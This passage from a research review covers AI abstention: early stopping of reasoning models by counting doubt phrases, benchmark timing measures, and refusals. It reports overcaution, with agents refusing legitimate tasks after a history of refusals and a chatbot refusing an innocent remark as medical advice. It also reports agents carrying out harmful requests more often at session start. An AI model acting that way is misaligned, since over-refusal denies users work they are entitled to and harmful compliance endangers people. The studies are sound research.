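where a proper abstention counts as correct. Across the nine models, search doubled this cost, from 382 to 765. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled it, from 517 to 1,492, although accuracy on answerable questions rose by only half a point and abstention fell by about one.

An agent can't use these averages to decide when to stop searching on a particular question. Seven searches may be too many for a question about the World Cup in 2030 and too few for one that links several articles. The search results also matter, because models abstained more often when the results included a statement that the answer was unknown or the premise false, much as they did with the search tool that could refuse. For the question about Georgia, searching can't show which Georgia the user meant,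 so the agent should ask before it searches.

### Stopping a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often write down doubts that they leave out of their answers. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these doubts as a signal to stop the model. They compared four models' reasoning on 400 school maths problems with their reasoning on the same problems with necessary information removed. This produced a list of 102 words and phrases that point to missing information, such as "impossible to determine". A program counts these phrases as the model writes and checks every 250 tokens whether to stop it.

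The simpler of their two rules uses the density of doubt, which is the number of phrases so far divided by the number of tokens so far:

1. Run the model on *n* sound problems.
2. For each problem, record the highest density at any check.
3. Use these values to set a cut-off in the same way as for group debates. With 99 problems and a 5% limit on premature stops, it is the 95th lowest value.
4. On a new problem, stop as soon as the density goes above the cut-off.

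The usual conformal guarantee then covers premature stops, and the developer doesn't need any examples of faulty problems to set the rule.

The other rule asks whether doubts are arriving faster than usual. If the average gap between phrases on sound problems is μ tokens, with standard deviation σ, and the model has written *N* of them in *t* tokens, the rule computes

*Z* = (*N* − *t*/μ)/√(*t*σ²/μ³)

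Suppose both μ and σ are 200. After 1,000 tokens, the expected count is five phrases. If the program has counted 12, *Z* is 7/√5, or about 3.1. With ten checks and a 5% limit on premature stops, the cut-off is about 2.6, so the program stops the model. The formula treats the gaps as independent, which is only roughly true of real text, so this version has no strict guarantee.

The researchers set both rules on ordinary school maths problems and tested 12 models on four other problem sets. Each table cell gives the share of sound problems stopped, then the share of faulty ones.

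| Rule | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the reasoning gets too long | 5% / 32% | 1% / 9% | 21% / 62% | 13% / 40% |
| Stop when entropy is too high | 5% / 45% | 1% / 15% | 19% / 55% | 3% / 15% |
| Rate of doubts | 4% / 70% | 3% / 47% | 1% / 71% | 1% / 66% |
| Density of doubts | 5% / 71% | 6% / 49% | 3% / 73% | 3% / 75% |

On their own, the models abstained on at most 9% of the faulty problems in any set. The two doubt rules stopped work on far more of them, saved 38–70% of the tokens on faulty problems, and kept premature stops near the 5% limit even on unfamiliar problems. A probe of the model's internal activity was less reliable on unfamiliar problems. For Qwen3-14B, it stopped work on about 40% of the sound problems in the two least familiar sets.

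The rules did worst on UMWP because many of its solutions end before the first check at 250 tokens. They also depend on the model expressing doubt, so they would not flag a model that confidently invents the missing number. And the developer must be able to read the model's reasoning, which some commercial services don't show in full.

### What the benchmarks record

None of these studies reports all three measures of timing.

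| | Premature stops | Steps after the warning | Irreversible actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Partly | No | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues, on searching | No | No, only total cost | Not applicable |
| Xie and colleagues, on reasoning | Yes | No, only tokens saved | Not applicable |

In AgentAbstain, an agent can fail a sound operational task by stopping too early or by trying and failing, and the main score combines the two. The benchmark records when each warning first becomes visible and logs every action. Liu and colleagues note that one could calculate the delay before each stop from these logs, but they don't report it. The search study counts needless abstentions together with wrong answers, so it can't show how often a model gave up too early.

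### How earlier refusals affect later ones

An agent may handle many requests in one session, and each refusal stays in its history. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested how earlier refusals affect seven open models. They filled the history with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the agent a legitimate task. The table shows how often the agent refused that task.

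| Model | No earlier refusals | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 1% | 9% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma4-4B | 16% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemma4-26B | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

One earlier refusal made little difference, but several made most of the smaller models and Llama-3.3-70B stop too early. The researchers wrote the refusals themselves and put nothing else in the history, so an agent's own refusals, scattered among completed tasks, might have a weaker effect. The study didn't test abstentions such as "no refund rule found".

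The main result from Sun and colleagues is that agents were most likely to carry out a harmful request when it came first in a session. After 20 routine tasks, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B avoided rose from 6% to 58%, and for Gemma4-26B from 83% to 92%. On average, the routine tasks didn't make the agents worse at using tools. Sun and colleagues suggest that routine work activates an "agent persona", but this is a guess, and some models also became safer after a history of random text.

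Clearing the whole history after a refusal would therefore remove a protection along with the problem. A developer could try deleting only the refused exchanges and keeping the completed tasks, but nobody has shown that this works. The agent would also need some other record of what it had declined, because otherwise a user could repeat the request.

### Refusing late in a conversation

The worked decision included no loss from stopping, but in some conversations the user loses more the later the model stops. Tang, Qian and colleagues studied refusals in mental health support in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026). They surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals in the United States, then interviewed 6 users and 10 professionals.

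Users said refusals broke a relationship that had felt supportive. One said of the moment when ChatGPT would no longer talk, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Gentler refusals that changed the subject didn't always help, and one user preferred blunt ones because she could at least tell what was happening. Several users also felt accused when the system treated an innocent remark as a risk. One had mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than it used to, and the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice.

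The study didn't compare early refusals with late ones, so it can't show that the same refusal hurts more after a long conversation. The interviews make this plausible, since users said their expectations grew with use. The sample is small, and the survey scenarios came mostly from complaints in the news and online. Participants rated the long-term effects of refusals as better than the immediate ones, at 4.1 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale. One user who was angry at the time later thought ChatGPT had been right to send him to seek help.

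A model can't always refuse early, because a user may not mention a danger until the hundredth message. The participants' suggestions mostly concern what the system should do before it refuses. They wanted it to explain its limits at the start and to ask what a user means before treating a remark as dangerous. If it still had to refuse, they wanted it to do so without blaming the user or leaving the conversation. One user proposed a "listening mode", in which people could keep writing but the model would no longer reply in its usual voice.
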